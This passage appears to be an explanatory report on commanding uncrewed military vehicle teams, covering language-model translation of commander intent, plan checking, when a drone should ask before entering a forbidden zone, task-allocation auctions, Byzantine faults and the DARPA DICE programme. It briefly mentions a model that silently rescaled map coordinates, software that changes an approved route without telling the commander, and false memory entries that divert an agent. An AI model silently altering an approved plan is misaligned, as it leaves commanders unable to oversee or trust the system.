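Suppose radar on the four surface vessels can watch 24 km of coast continuously, which leaves 16 km for the aircraft. Two of the eight aircraft are always refuelling, so each of the other six has about 2.7 km to cover. At 25 metres per second, a sweep there and back takes about 213 seconds. A boat that arrives at the end of a stretch just after the aircraft has turned could go unseen for three and a half minutes.

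The plan can work if the two minutes start at detection, but it fails if they start when the boat arrives. Meeting that stricter deadline would take eleven aircraft in the air instead of six, and that allows no time to send the report. The commander may never have thought about the difference, but now that the check has revealed it, she can decide which version she wants. If she wants the stricter one, she can shorten the stretch of coast, extend the deadline or find more aircraft.

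Extra drones can save less time than a commander would expect. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) simulated reconnaissance missions that each began with a one-sentence instruction in plain language. Average flight time fell only from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 seconds with five, because every drone still had to fly to the area and back. The paper suggests showing the operator a forecast of flight time before launch.

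### What a language model adds, and why something else checks it

The idea of a machine that translates a commander's intent is at least two decades old. *Using Intelligent Agents to Control Teams of Robotic or Simulated Entities* (Wood and Zaientz, 2004) described a "tasking agent" that would reason about the commander's intent, ask when an order was ambiguous, offer options, and translate the approved order into robot commands. The obstacle was that machines lacked common sense. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a person told to put down a glass of water would look for a table, but a robot that took the order literally might drop the glass. One partial solution was controlled English, a restricted form of the language for a particular field, but it can fail in new situations.

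A language model can handle almost any phrasing and has broad background knowledge. It would probably infer that a fishing zone contains nets, which endanger a surface vessel's propeller but not an aircraft. That inference is useful if right, but the zone may be off limits for another reason.

The model's errors can also be as fluent as its correct answers. *ReasonSTL* (2026) documents typical mistakes in translating requirements into signal temporal logic. In one, a model translated "surges past 75 amperes" as a special event, when the requirement only concerned a current above 75. Another translation moved part of a condition outside the time span it belonged to. A similar mistake could make the reporting rule apply only to a boat that speeds for all six hours.

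Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, therefore have the model express each mission twice, as a task tree and as temporal-logic formulas. A separate algorithm then checks the two for contradictions. In their example, two trucks must drive to their destinations within 20 seconds, and a robotic arm then unloads them. The model's first plan started the driving and the unloading together, but its formula required a truck to arrive before the arm touched its load. The algorithm detected this contradiction using only the order of events.

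A second program, which computes the actual movements, found that the trucks would meet where their routes crossed. The model proposed a detour, but it made one truck miss the deadline. The program reported this failure and its cause to the model, and the model's next routes worked.

The early checker never rejects a consistent pair, but it misses many errors. It cannot check deadlines because the task tree gives the order of events but not their duration, so the second program would have to check the two-minute rule. A bigger weakness is that it compares the model's plan with the model's own formulas. If the model applies the fishing-zone rule only to surface vessels in both, the two agree and pass the check, so the commander has to catch the error herself.

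### Read-back and release

Grant could judge the plan Sherman sent in reply to his letter because he was a general too. A commander who receives a page of formulas is less able to judge it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. They also tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate on valid rules but less accurate on the faulty ones that a read-back is meant to catch. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines misconceptions about linear temporal logic, a related but simpler notation, so the concern is not limited to one notation.

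Barnes and colleagues recommend showing the operator the plan, the reasoning behind it and the predicted outcome. In three military test settings, this helped people use good suggestions and reject bad ones, although each trial involved a single decision about a static situation. For the coast watch, the software could show the routes on a map, forecast the longest gap, and state that no vehicle, including aircraft, will enter the zone. It could then show a case for the commander to accept or reject, in which a boat enters the zone at 30 knots and aircraft four stops at the edge and soon loses it. A commander who would approve $\Box(x_i\notin Z)$ without thinking may well object to that outcome.

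Sautenkov and colleagues' system shows the planned waypoints on a map before dispatch. In five of its 11 failed missions, the plan had no waypoint near the incident. An attentive operator might have noticed this, but the study had no human participants and so did not test it.

Once the commander approves the plan, the software should load exactly that version onto the vehicles, with the same hard limits on each, and keep a copy. If the software later changes a route without telling her, even to improve it, the vehicles will be following a plan she did not approve. Even with the right plan loaded, the vehicles may not keep to it for six hours.

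### How often does translation work?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026, including work by Dai and Sautenkov and their colleagues, measured how often a plain-language order led to a successful mission. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had six language models each direct ten simulated drones. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) describes software that turns orders into code for robot teams.

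| Experiment | Task set | Success | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* | Nine missions, five runs each, GPT-4.1 | 100%, 93% and 87% as missions grew harder, using an expert's template for the order | More failures on advanced missions |
| Iannoli and colleagues, area coverage | 400 × 300 m area, ten runs per model, with a planning tool | 100% for GLM 4.7; 20% for GPT-5.2 | Drones not landed or not disarmed |
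| Iannoli and colleagues, formation | Star formation on deliberately awkward routes, ten runs per model | 60% for the best model, GPT-5.2 | Collisions; unfinished missions |
| Iannoli and colleagues, irrigation | Collect four sensor readings and apply a rule, ten runs per model | 90% for GLM 4.7; 40% for GPT-5.2 | Wrong decisions on complete data |
| Dai and colleagues | 28 missions in seven scenes, five runs each | 87.9% with GPT-5 | Missed time constraints; part of the order dropped |
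| Sautenkov and colleagues | 255 reconnaissance missions, one to five drones | 95.7% | No waypoint near the incident; incident in view but not reported |

These percentages measure different things. Sautenkov and colleagues counted a mission as successful if at least one reported image showed the incident. But a typical mission produced 37 reported images, and in a typical wildfire mission only 57 per cent of the reported images showed the fire. On the coast, that many false alarms would ruin the attempt to keep radio use low. Iannoli and colleagues were much stricter, requiring every drone to reach its place, land and disarm without a collision. GPT-5.2 often got the drones to their places but failed to finish, so it failed at an implied task.

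The irrigation results are the most worrying because the rule was so simple: irrigate if average humidity is 57 per cent or lower, or if average temperature is at least 30 degrees. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90 per cent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 per cent. One irrigated too often and the other too rarely. A line of ordinary code would apply this rule correctly every time. So once a model has translated "fast" into 25 knots, code should compare the speeds with that number.

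Sautenkov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about geometry after a model in an early prototype silently rescaled the map coordinates and shifted every route. They moved the route calculations into fixed software. In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), a Llama model gave robots new actions during the mission. Its search commands were sensible, but it could not coordinate the robots while they carried an object together. Newer models may do better, but these results favour using a model to translate the commander's goal into tasks before launch and leaving moment-to-moment control to other software.

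Dai and colleagues also tested how much the checks help. With GPT-5, success fell from 87.9 to 73.6 per cent without the early check, and to 54.3 per cent when the model could not replan after the second program reported a failure. When the model was told that something had gone wrong but not why, success was 63.6 per cent. The early check raised success by less than three percentage points with the other two models, so specific feedback on failures seems to matter more.

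Their overall success rate does not distinguish between two importantly different kinds of failure. By calculation, 12 of the 140 GPT-5 runs ended without a plan. Five more produced a plan that the software accepted but that did not do what the order required. In one of these, the model responded to a collision warning by sending the trucks one after the other, although the order required them to move in parallel. A commander who gets no plan knows that she needs another one, but the software gave no warning about these five faulty plans, which were about one in 26 of those it accepted.

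None of these experiments included an opponent who jams radios or hides. The closest maritime parallel, *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026), is civilian. It proposes that a language model decide whether to send an aircraft, a surface vessel or both to inspect a port.

### May aircraft four follow the boat?

Aircraft four is following a boat at 30 knots when the boat turns into the fishing zone. The commander prohibited entry, but she presumably also wants to know where the boat goes. Following it would do no harm if the zone is there to protect nets, but could cause an incident if a neighbouring state claims those waters. An explanation in her statement of intent of why the zone was closed would probably have settled whether to follow.

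The aircraft can ask, refuse or guess. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, treats this as a choice with prices. His full table also covers ambiguous and impossible instructions, but his prices for clear and unsafe ones fit the fishing zone well:

| Action | Loss if she would permit entry | Loss if she would forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 0 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Stay out | 4 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the commander would permit entry. The expected losses are then

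$$L_{\text{enter}}=20(1-p),\qquad L_{\text{ask}}=2-p,\qquad L_{\text{stay out}}=4p.$$

At $p=0.8$ they are 4, 1.2 and 3.2, so the aircraft should ask. Entering without asking is best only when $p$ exceeds 18/19, or about 95 per cent.

If the radio fails, the aircraft can no longer ask. Entering is then better than staying out when $p$ is above 5/6, about 83 per cent. At $p=0.8$ the aircraft stays out, but at $p=0.9$ it enters, whereas with a working radio it would have asked. The arithmetic is correct for these values, but it makes the aircraft take more risk when nobody can correct it. Many commanders would want it to take less. They can make the zone a hard limit that applies whatever the probability, except where they have approved an exception in advance.

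Derner tested the method on written instructions with three small language models, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions its average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. In new robot settings it was significantly better in only nine of 18 comparisons and significantly worse in none. It also needs eleven model outputs per decision, which may be too slow on a small aircraft. The main difficulty for military use is estimating $p$, because a system that learned its probabilities from household instructions has little basis for judging what this commander would say about this zone.

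Asking is best when an answer is likely to arrive in time. But it uses the radio, and the boat covers more than 900 metres for every minute the aircraft waits. *CIRRA* (2026), which describes household robots, pairs each question with a short list of possible meanings. On the coast, such a list would let the commander reply with a single letter. Refusing keeps the aircraft within its limits but may lose the boat. It can also be unsafe, since a damaged aircraft whose only way home crosses the zone would have to ditch if it refused to enter. Guessing makes sense when a mistake would do little harm, such as starting a sweep from the wrong end.

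The easiest time to ask is during the read-back, when the radio still works and no boat is getting away. The commander could then approve a rule for when a boat enters the zone. Aircraft would stay outside, report the boat's last position and course once, and watch the exits. If they requested permission to enter and got no answer within 30 seconds, they would still stay outside. The order to the wounded soldier's vehicle lacked an instruction for when no answer came. The commander will not foresee every case, so she also needs a default for when no rule applies and no answer comes. A sensible default is to keep the hard limits, choose the action that is easiest to undo, and report when the link returns. For aircraft four, that means circling at the edge of the zone.

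## How do the agents divide the work among themselves?

While aircraft four circles at the edge of the fishing zone, its own stretch of coast is unwatched, so another aircraft has to cover it. *Task allocation* means deciding which agent does which task, and in what order. A team allocates tasks before launch and again whenever a vehicle breaks down or new work turns up.

Trying every possible assignment soon becomes impractical as teams grow. Three aircraft can share three tasks, one each, in six ways, but twelve vehicles can share twelve tasks in 479,001,600 ways. Mathematicians have fast, exact methods for assigning one task to each vehicle. The problem is much harder when a vehicle can take several tasks in a row, because the effort each task takes then depends on where the vehicle has just been. Poor radio links make it harder still, since no single machine has the figures for every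 vehicle. Many designers therefore use auctions, in which each vehicle needs only its own figures.

### An auction by hand

Suppose three aircraft are free and the commander wants them to look at a cove, a headland and a wreck. The table gives each aircraft's flying time in minutes.

| | Cove | Headland | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Aircraft B | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Aircraft C | 7 | 10 | 6 |

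Each aircraft bids its flying time on every open task, and the lowest bid wins.

1. The lowest of the nine bids is A's 4 minutes for the cove, so A takes the cove and stops bidding.
2. B and C bid on the headland and the wreck. C's 6 minutes for the wreck is the lowest bid.
3. B gets the headland, at 11 minutes.

The total is 21 minutes. The best plan takes 17, with A at the headland, B at the cove and C at the wreck. The auction did not produce this plan because A took the cove, where it was one minute faster than B, and left B the headland, where A would have been five minutes faster. The bids did not reflect what would be left for the other agents.

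Suppose C's engine fails right after the auction. A and B keep their tasks and re-auction only the wreck, each bidding the extra time the wreck would add to its route. The wreck is 7 minutes from the cove and 5 from the headland. A would go there after the cove, so it bids 7. B can fly to the wreck first and then on to the headland, which takes 13 minutes instead of 11, so it bids 2 and wins. The new total is 17 minutes, and A's route stays the same.

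Replanning from scratch could reduce the total to 16 minutes by sending A to the headland and the wreck, and B to the cove. But both aircraft would have to change course to save one minute, so the local repair looks sensible here. After many repairs, the plan may be far from the best one, and it makes sense to replan from scratch.

A could also visit all three places while B does nothing. The total travel time would still be 16 minutes, but the last place would be visited after 16 minutes instead of 11. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, distinguish MinSum, which minimizes total travel, from MinMax, which minimizes the longest route. The choice matters when reports have to be combined. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an Australian Army article, warns that if one agent returns its data after 10 minutes and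 another after 30, the gap may make the information unusable.

### Doing without the auctioneer

In *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, Choi, Brunet and How (2009) showed how vehicles can compare bids among themselves, without a central auctioneer. In their *consensus-based bundle algorithm*, each vehicle bids on a list of tasks, called a bundle. The bids are scores, so the highest wins.

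Each aircraft builds a bundle of tasks one at a time, up to a set limit. At each step, it tries the tasks at every position in its route and adds the one that would raise its score most. It skips any task for which it has a record of a higher bid from another aircraft.

**Exchanging bids.** Each aircraft keeps a table of the highest bid it knows of for each task and which aircraft made it. It sends the table to the aircraft within radio range, and they pass the information on.

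If an aircraft learns of a higher bid on a task in its bundle, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, then rebuilds its bundle. A fixed rule settles ties, and the process ends when the tables stop changing.

For example, say A has added the cove with a bid of 10, then the headland with 8, then the wreck with 6. It learns that B has bid 9 on the headland. A keeps the cove but drops the headland. It also drops the wreck, because it calculated that bid assuming it would already be at the headland. From the cove, the wreck is worth only 4 to A, so C can now win it with a bid of 5.

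Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the scores, the vehicles always reach an assignment without conflicts, even if they begin with different pictures of the situation. They also proved a lower limit on its value, which is half the best possible score. The main condition is diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. If $s(j\mid B)$ is the score that task $j$ adds to a bundle $B$, then for any other task $k$

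$$s(j\mid B)\;\ge\;s(j\mid B\cup\{k\}).$$

In other words, a task never becomes more valuable because the aircraft has already taken on another one.

The guarantee of at least half the best possible score is easiest to explain when each vehicle takes one task. A winning bid can rule out at most two assignments in the best plan, the one meant for the winning vehicle and the one that gave its task to another vehicle. Neither was worth more than the winning bid, or it would have won first, so together they are worth at most twice that bid. Suppose vehicle A scores 10 at the cove and 9 at the headland, while vehicle B scores 9 at the cove and 0 at the headland. A takes the cove, B gets nothing for the headland, and the team scores 10 out of a possible 18. The guarantee applies to scores, so it does not mean that flying time will be at most double the minimum. It also takes the bids as given,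 so if an aircraft has misjudged its position, the guarantee is based on an incorrect total.

Many military tasks do not meet the condition. A photograph of one side of a boat may be worth little until another aircraft or a second pass photographs the other side. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) addresses this problem in satellites, whose scores are not strictly submodular. It adjusts the bids so that the satellites can still reach agreement. But the adjusted bids differ from the true scores, so the half-value guarantee may not hold. Checking whether to stop bidding also took so much computing time that it left no room for scheduling.

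*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes the bundle algorithm as a widely adopted baseline but criticizes it for treating tasks as independent. In the paper's alternative, agents bid on groups of tasks that are close together and can contest a group that another agent holds. This should help when one aircraft could search a cluster of coves in a single pass.

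### When messages go missing

As with the ridge in the valley search, a lost bid can leave a task with two aircraft or none. Lott and Honary report that earlier tests of the bundle algorithm on realistic, unreliable networks found both problems.

Their own benchmark compared six decentralised methods in simulations where four robots had to visit ten known targets on a 19 by 19 grid. It covered 500 layouts and 25 radio conditions, 24 of which degraded the messages in some way. It also tested how well robots using each method could agree on a plan before moving. Two methods stayed reliable in every condition. In one, each robot predicts what its neighbours will do and corrects the prediction when messages contradict it. In the other, each robot solves the whole assignment problem by itself, so robots with the same information reach the same answer without bargaining. Three others, including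 a version of the bundle algorithm for irregular communication, became unreliable as radio conditions worsened.

Under degraded communication, the longest route any robot travelled averaged 24.49 steps with an evolutionary search over whole-team plans, the lowest of any method. It averaged 24.78 steps, about 1 per cent more, when every robot solved the whole problem. But with perfect communication, the robots needed 1.346 seconds of computation to agree on a plan before moving with the evolutionary search, and 4.88 milliseconds with the other method. For a small aircraft with a weak processor, that saving in computation is probably a good reason to accept the longer route.

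The benchmark is still easier than a battlefield. The targets never moved or hid, and the messages that prevented collisions were delayed but always arrived, whereas a jammer would block them too.

### When an agent sends false reports

A vehicle that goes silent has a *benign* fault. A *Byzantine* fault is worse because the vehicle keeps transmitting but may send anything, including different messages to different neighbours. A broken sensor or an enemy who has taken control of the vehicle can cause this.

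Suppose three aircraft must agree on whether there is a boat in the cove, and one of them may be faulty. Aircraft B receives "boat" from A. It asks C what A reported, and C answers "no boat". Either A sent two different reports or C is misquoting A. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which aircraft to ignore.

A fourth aircraft, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each pass on what they received from A to the other two, and each accepts the majority version. If A is working correctly and D is faulty, B has two reports of a boat and one of no boat, so it correctly concludes that there is a boat. If A is faulty and sends "boat" to B and C but "no boat" to D, all three have the same set of reports and reach the same conclusion.

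The general result is a classic of computer science from around 1980. If messages are unsigned, a team that must tolerate $f$ faulty agents needs at least

$$n\ge 3f+1$$

agents in total. Twelve vehicles can therefore tolerate three faulty ones, and tolerating four takes thirteen. A hundred agents can tolerate 33.

Digital signatures relax this requirement, because C can no longer alter A's report without the others noticing. They do not prevent A itself from sending false reports, since a captured aircraft still has a valid key. The result also assumes that messages arrive within a known time. If delays have no limit, as under heavy jamming, and even one agent may stop working, no procedure can guarantee agreement unless it uses some randomness.

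Agents can also agree on something false. B, C and D may all accept A's report of a boat that does not exist. If all twelve vehicles run the same image software and a decoy fools it, they will all make the same mistake, even if each accurately reports what its software detects, and a vote will not reveal the error. DARPA recognises this danger in its plans for DICE, which call for test missions that show whether agents combine contradictory evidence or end up "amplifying shared priors".

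Auctions are vulnerable to a cruder attack. A captured aircraft can bid a flying time of zero on every task, win them all and carry out none, while the other aircraft relay its bids. The others can check bids against the aircraft's known position and re-auction a task if no progress has been made by a deadline. DARPA also wants agents to track one another's reputations so that they can isolate unreliable ones. That works best against an agent that misbehaves early, but an attacker could have a captured aircraft behave well for hours before dropping an important task.

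### What the messages cost

All this bargaining uses radio time. If every agent messages every other, the number of messages grows roughly with $n^2$. If messages spread along branching paths, it can grow with $n\log n$. If each agent sends a small, fixed number, it grows with $n$. The last column shows how long the messages would take on one shared channel that carries 1,000 a second.

| Growth | 100 agents | 100,000 agents | Time for 100,000 agents |
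|---|---|---|---|
| $n^2$ | 10,000 | 10 billion | 116 days |
| $n\log_2 n$ | 664 | 1.66 million | 28 minutes |
| $n$ | 100 | 100,000 | 100 seconds |

Real teams would use many channels at once, so the times only show the proportions. The formulas leave out constants such as the number of auction rounds, and five rounds take five times as many messages as one. For the twelve vehicles on the coast, even $n^2$ is only 144, so every vehicle can message every other, but this is no longer possible with thousands of agents.

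Agents that communicate only with their neighbours send fewer messages, but each has fewer independent reports to compare when a neighbour sends false ones.

### How DICE plans to reach 100,000 agents

DARPA published its call for DICE proposals on 10 June 2026, with a deadline of 25 August. It expected to make several awards and said it would not release funding details. The programme is to last 36 months. Research teams will build an *adaptor*, software that attaches to each agent, coordinates it with the others and keeps it in its assigned role. A separate group will build the simulation and run the tests.

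DARPA leaves the method open, but its main illustration is an auction. A person gives the mission to any agents within reach. An agent with no relevant skill forwards the mission unchanged. An agent that can do part of it claims that part, perhaps with a bid, and broadcasts the rest. An agent that can do all the remaining work may offer to take it. If an agent fails, the others re-auction its task without replanning the whole mission, much as A and B did with the wreck.

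This is harder than sharing out flights. An aircraft can calculate how long it needs to reach a cove, but a language model that bids to analyse an intelligence report has to estimate its own competence. If it overrates itself, it wins work it does badly. Some duties could also be left without an agent to do them. On the coast, one agent might claim the job of detecting fast boats and another the job of reporting, and each might assume the other is responsible for meeting the two-minute deadline.

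DARPA's targets, which it calls notional, rise steeply:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages in a whole mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Growth in messages needed to recover from a disruption | $n^2$ | $n\log n$ | $n$ |
| Failed or compromised agents | 20%, benign | 20%, Byzantine | 33% |
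| Opponent in the evaluation | Centrally orchestrated team | Other DICE teams | Other DICE teams |

A prospective bidder asked DARPA about the number of messages, which seems to go up and down at the same time. DARPA answered that the totals measure the scale of a mission, while the growth formulas measure how efficiently a team recovers when something goes wrong.

Even so, the numbers are hard to reconcile. For 500 agents, $n^2$ is 250,000 messages, 50 times the total for a whole Phase 1 mission, so the recovery target for that phase, taken at face value, is barely a constraint. The mission totals are much tighter, at ten messages per agent in every phase. That is very few for dividing up a long mission, agreeing on the facts and repairing the plan several times. DARPA admits that a naive version of its own auction would need several rounds.

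The Phase 3 target for faulty agents is about as high as the classic result allows. If messages are unsigned, 100,000 agents can tolerate at most 33,333 Byzantine ones, and the target of 33 per cent is 33,000. Another classic result is that any procedure that guarantees agreement without randomness needs, in the worst case, a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of faulty agents. For 33,000 faulty agents that means hundreds of millions of messages, while the Phase 3 target is for messages to grow in line with the total number of agents, which is only 100,000. The teams will have to use randomness, for instance by polling small samples of agents, or do without full agreement. DARPA seems to expect this, since it asks bidders how their systems would act safely without full consensus.

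The most important comparison comes in month 8, when the decentralised teams face a centrally orchestrated system built by the testers. The testers release this system to the teams in month 6 and can keep improving it until the evaluation, so the teams are less likely to win just because their opponent is weak. After Phase 1, the plan has no central baseline, and the DICE teams only play one another. DARPA will therefore learn from these contests whether decentralised teams do better with 500 agents and mostly benign failures, but not whether they still do better with 100,000 agents or under attack, which are the conditions that are supposed to justify decentralisation.

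### When does a central planner do better?

A central planner needs relatively few messages. If every agent sends one report and receives one order, a team of $n$ agents needs $2n$ messages, or 200,000 for 100,000 agents. DICE hopes to reach the same linear growth rate in its final phase. The drawback, and DARPA's main objection, is that all those messages go through one machine, which has to process them quickly and survive.

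Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, provide the most careful comparison for software agents. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest were of the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation. In the central teams an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. In the decentralised teams all the agents debated with one another until they reached a consensus. These were the average success rates on four of the six sets of tasks:

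| Task | One agent | Central team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 62% | 66.4% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The type of task mattered far more than the type of team. Financial analysis splits easily, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In the planning game, each step depends on the one before, and both kinds of team did much worse than a single agent. A single agent built a wall in three moves, but a central team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Central teams also did worse than a single agent on the two sets of tasks missing from the table, software repair and command-line work.

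The study's error figures are weaker support for a central planner than they appear to be. It reports that errors grew 17.2 times in teams without any coordination and 4.4 times in teams with a central planner. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the increase was only 1.1 to 1.3 times. The 17.2 figure also comes from agents that never communicated, so it is weak evidence about teams whose members negotiate.

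Kim and colleagues also fitted a model that picked the best kind of organisation for 87 per cent of held-out cases. They found that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than 45 per cent of the time, though decentralised teams still improved on a single agent at office work, which the single agent already did well. The model explains just over a third of the variation in performance, so it is better at ranking the options than at predicting how well any of them will work.

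In its briefing for bidders, DARPA cites what is evidently this study as proof that existing multi-agent systems adapt poorly. The study did find large losses in the planning game, but the decentralised teams suffered them too. The obvious lesson is to use one agent for that kind of work. But the study cannot refute DARPA's case, because it included no orchestrator failures, jammed links or false reports. DARPA also points to the AgentNet system, which did better than scripted workflows, but acknowledges that decentralised methods have so far scaled only to a limited extent on simple missions.

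There is also little evidence on team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested groups of agents that build web applications. The amount of text the models processed per agent was lowest at about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. This result doesn't show which team size builds the best software. But DICE starts with 500 agents, so it will need a much more efficient way to coordinate.

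A central planner is usually the better choice when its links are reliable, the work is predictable and the tasks strongly affect one another. A planner with all nine flying times would have found the 17-minute plan that the auction missed. DARPA expects central orchestration to work better for some uses with well-defined workflows.

How reliable the links must be depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that losing the planner delays the three aircraft by 20 minutes, and let $q$ be the probability that this happens. The expected total is then

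$$17+20q$$

minutes, compared with 21 for the auction. The central planner does better if $q$ is below 20 per cent. On a quiet coast it probably is, but near a capable jammer it may well not be.

The aircraft can also carry the auction software as a backup. If that cuts the delay from 20 minutes to 5, the central planner is worth using as long as $q$ is below 80 per cent. This makes a hybrid attractive even where the links are poor. The aircraft need a clear rule for when to stop waiting for the planner. Otherwise, one may still be following the old plan after another has started bidding, and both may fly to the wreck.

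## How do the agents learn and adapt?

When aircraft C's engine failed and the other two re-auctioned the wreck, the team adapted, but no aircraft learned anything. Developers call this "adaptive", and they use the same word for software that rewrites part of itself. The label covers at least four kinds of change, so a commander can infer little from it. In the table, *weights* are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts.

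| What changes | Example on the coast watch | During a mission? | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan, under fixed rules | The others take over a lost aircraft's stretch | Yes, routinely | High: the same inputs give the same plan |
| The behaviour in use, from a fixed set | Aircraft four goes from "patrol" to "follow" | Yes | Fairly high: testers can try each behaviour, though not every sequence |
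| Information in memory | An aircraft notes that the wind pushes it south | Yes | Lower: it depends on what the aircraft has met so far |
| The weights | Engineers retrain the software on last week's flights | Possible, but normally between missions | Lowest: behaviour can change in unrelated situations |

Replanning can be mistaken for learning. An AUSA article describes Army-funded software that robots use to exchange proposed routes and weigh the information each route would gain against the energy it would use. In a simulated area that was half muddy and half windy, the ground robots ended up on the windy side and the aircraft on the muddy side. The article calls this learning, but as described, the robots only recalculated their routes with the same formula.

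Switching between behaviours can be just as simple. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes sea trials in which pairs of uncrewed boats played capture the flag. In one entry, both boats attacked until an opponent entered their half, then both turned back to tag it. The rule works for any number of boats, so it still works if one is lost. In another entry, each boat watched an opponent, judged whether it was attacking and how aggressive it was, and chose a response to match. If the opponent had not crossed the midline after about two minutes, the boat classified it as a defender. An enemy can also predict such rules, and could wait two minutes before attacking. Each boat in that entry also ignored its partner.

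Memory lets an agent use new information while its weights stay the same. An aircraft can infer the wind from its last few sweeps, and a person can add a note to a language model's prompt, the text it reads before it acts. Two identical aircraft may then behave differently in the afternoon because they gathered different information in the morning. A false entry can also stay in memory and divert an agent from its goal.

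Changing the weights during a mission is harder. The aircraft would need feedback on whether each action was good, and that feedback may arrive hours later or never. A change could also make earlier test results obsolete. In the experiments with real vehicles described below, training took place beforehand.

### One reward for the whole team

*Multi-agent reinforcement learning* trains several agents together by trial and error, usually in simulation, on a numerical reward. Each agent learns a *policy*, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action. Researchers usually describe the setting as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, but agent $i$ sees only its own part of it. The agent chooses an action $a_t^i$, the world moves to a new state that depends partly on chance, and the team receives a reward $R$. As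 *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) explains, the reward is identical for every agent. Training looks for the policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n$ that earn the team the most on average:

$$\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\right].$$

The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so a point earned soon counts for more than a point earned late.

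A shared reward gives the agents the same goal but doesn't show how much each one contributed. Suppose aircraft A can either check a cove, which is worth 2 points, or circle, which is worth nothing. Aircraft B is following a boat and earns 10 points if it keeps the boat in view, which it does on half of its flights. In one simulated flight, A checks the cove and B loses the boat, so both receive 2 points. In the next, A circles and B keeps the boat in view, so both receive 10. Circling therefore seems five times as valuable for A as checking the cove, and training makes A more likely to circle.

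B's luck averages out over many flights, but A needs about 50 flights with each choice before the 2 points from its own choice amount to two standard errors. With eleven partners like B, A needs about 550 flights with each choice, and the partners' behaviour also changes as they learn. Researchers call the difficulty of separating one agent's contribution from its partners' the *credit assignment* problem.

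The usual remedy is to train agents with shared information and have them act on local information. In a simulator, a separate network called a critic receives the whole state and every agent's action. It can estimate that, with B keeping the boat, the team would have earned 12 points instead of 10 if A had checked the cove rather than circled. Training then makes A less likely to circle. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes how such a critic updates a separate policy for each agent. The aircraft do not need the critic in flight. *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* (2023) examines another approach, which splits the team's expected reward into one value per agent, so that the best choice for each agent is also the best for the team. This is easy when the agents' contributions add up,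 but harder when they depend on one another, as with the photographs of a boat's two sides.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) points out that the arrangement needs central facilities during training. For armed forces, the simulated opponent is probably a bigger problem, because the critic can only evaluate actions against enemies programmed into the simulator.

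Designers can also avoid the problem by rewarding agents individually. *IDEA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains pairs of ground vehicles, defines a shared reward in its formal model, but in its detailed settings each vehicle earns 2 points for reaching its own destination as well as 5 for the team's success. This makes each vehicle's contribution clearer, but the individual rewards have to be small enough that no vehicle gains by getting in the other's way.

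### Working with strangers

Agents that train together develop habits that work only with one another. Suppose two aircraft, A and B, learn that whenever both see a boat, A passes north of it and B passes south. Another pair, trained separately, learns the opposite. Both pairs perform perfectly. But if the first pair's B breaks down and the second pair's B replaces it, both aircraft go north, as they learned to, leaving the south side unwatched, and they may collide.

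*Ad hoc teamwork* research studies agents that can cooperate with teammates they have never met. The designer controls only one agent, as *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) explains, rather than all of them as in ordinary multi-agent training. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the main assumptions: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the newcomer cannot control its teammates, and the teammates are cooperative. The last assumption fails if an enemy has captured one of the team's aircraft.

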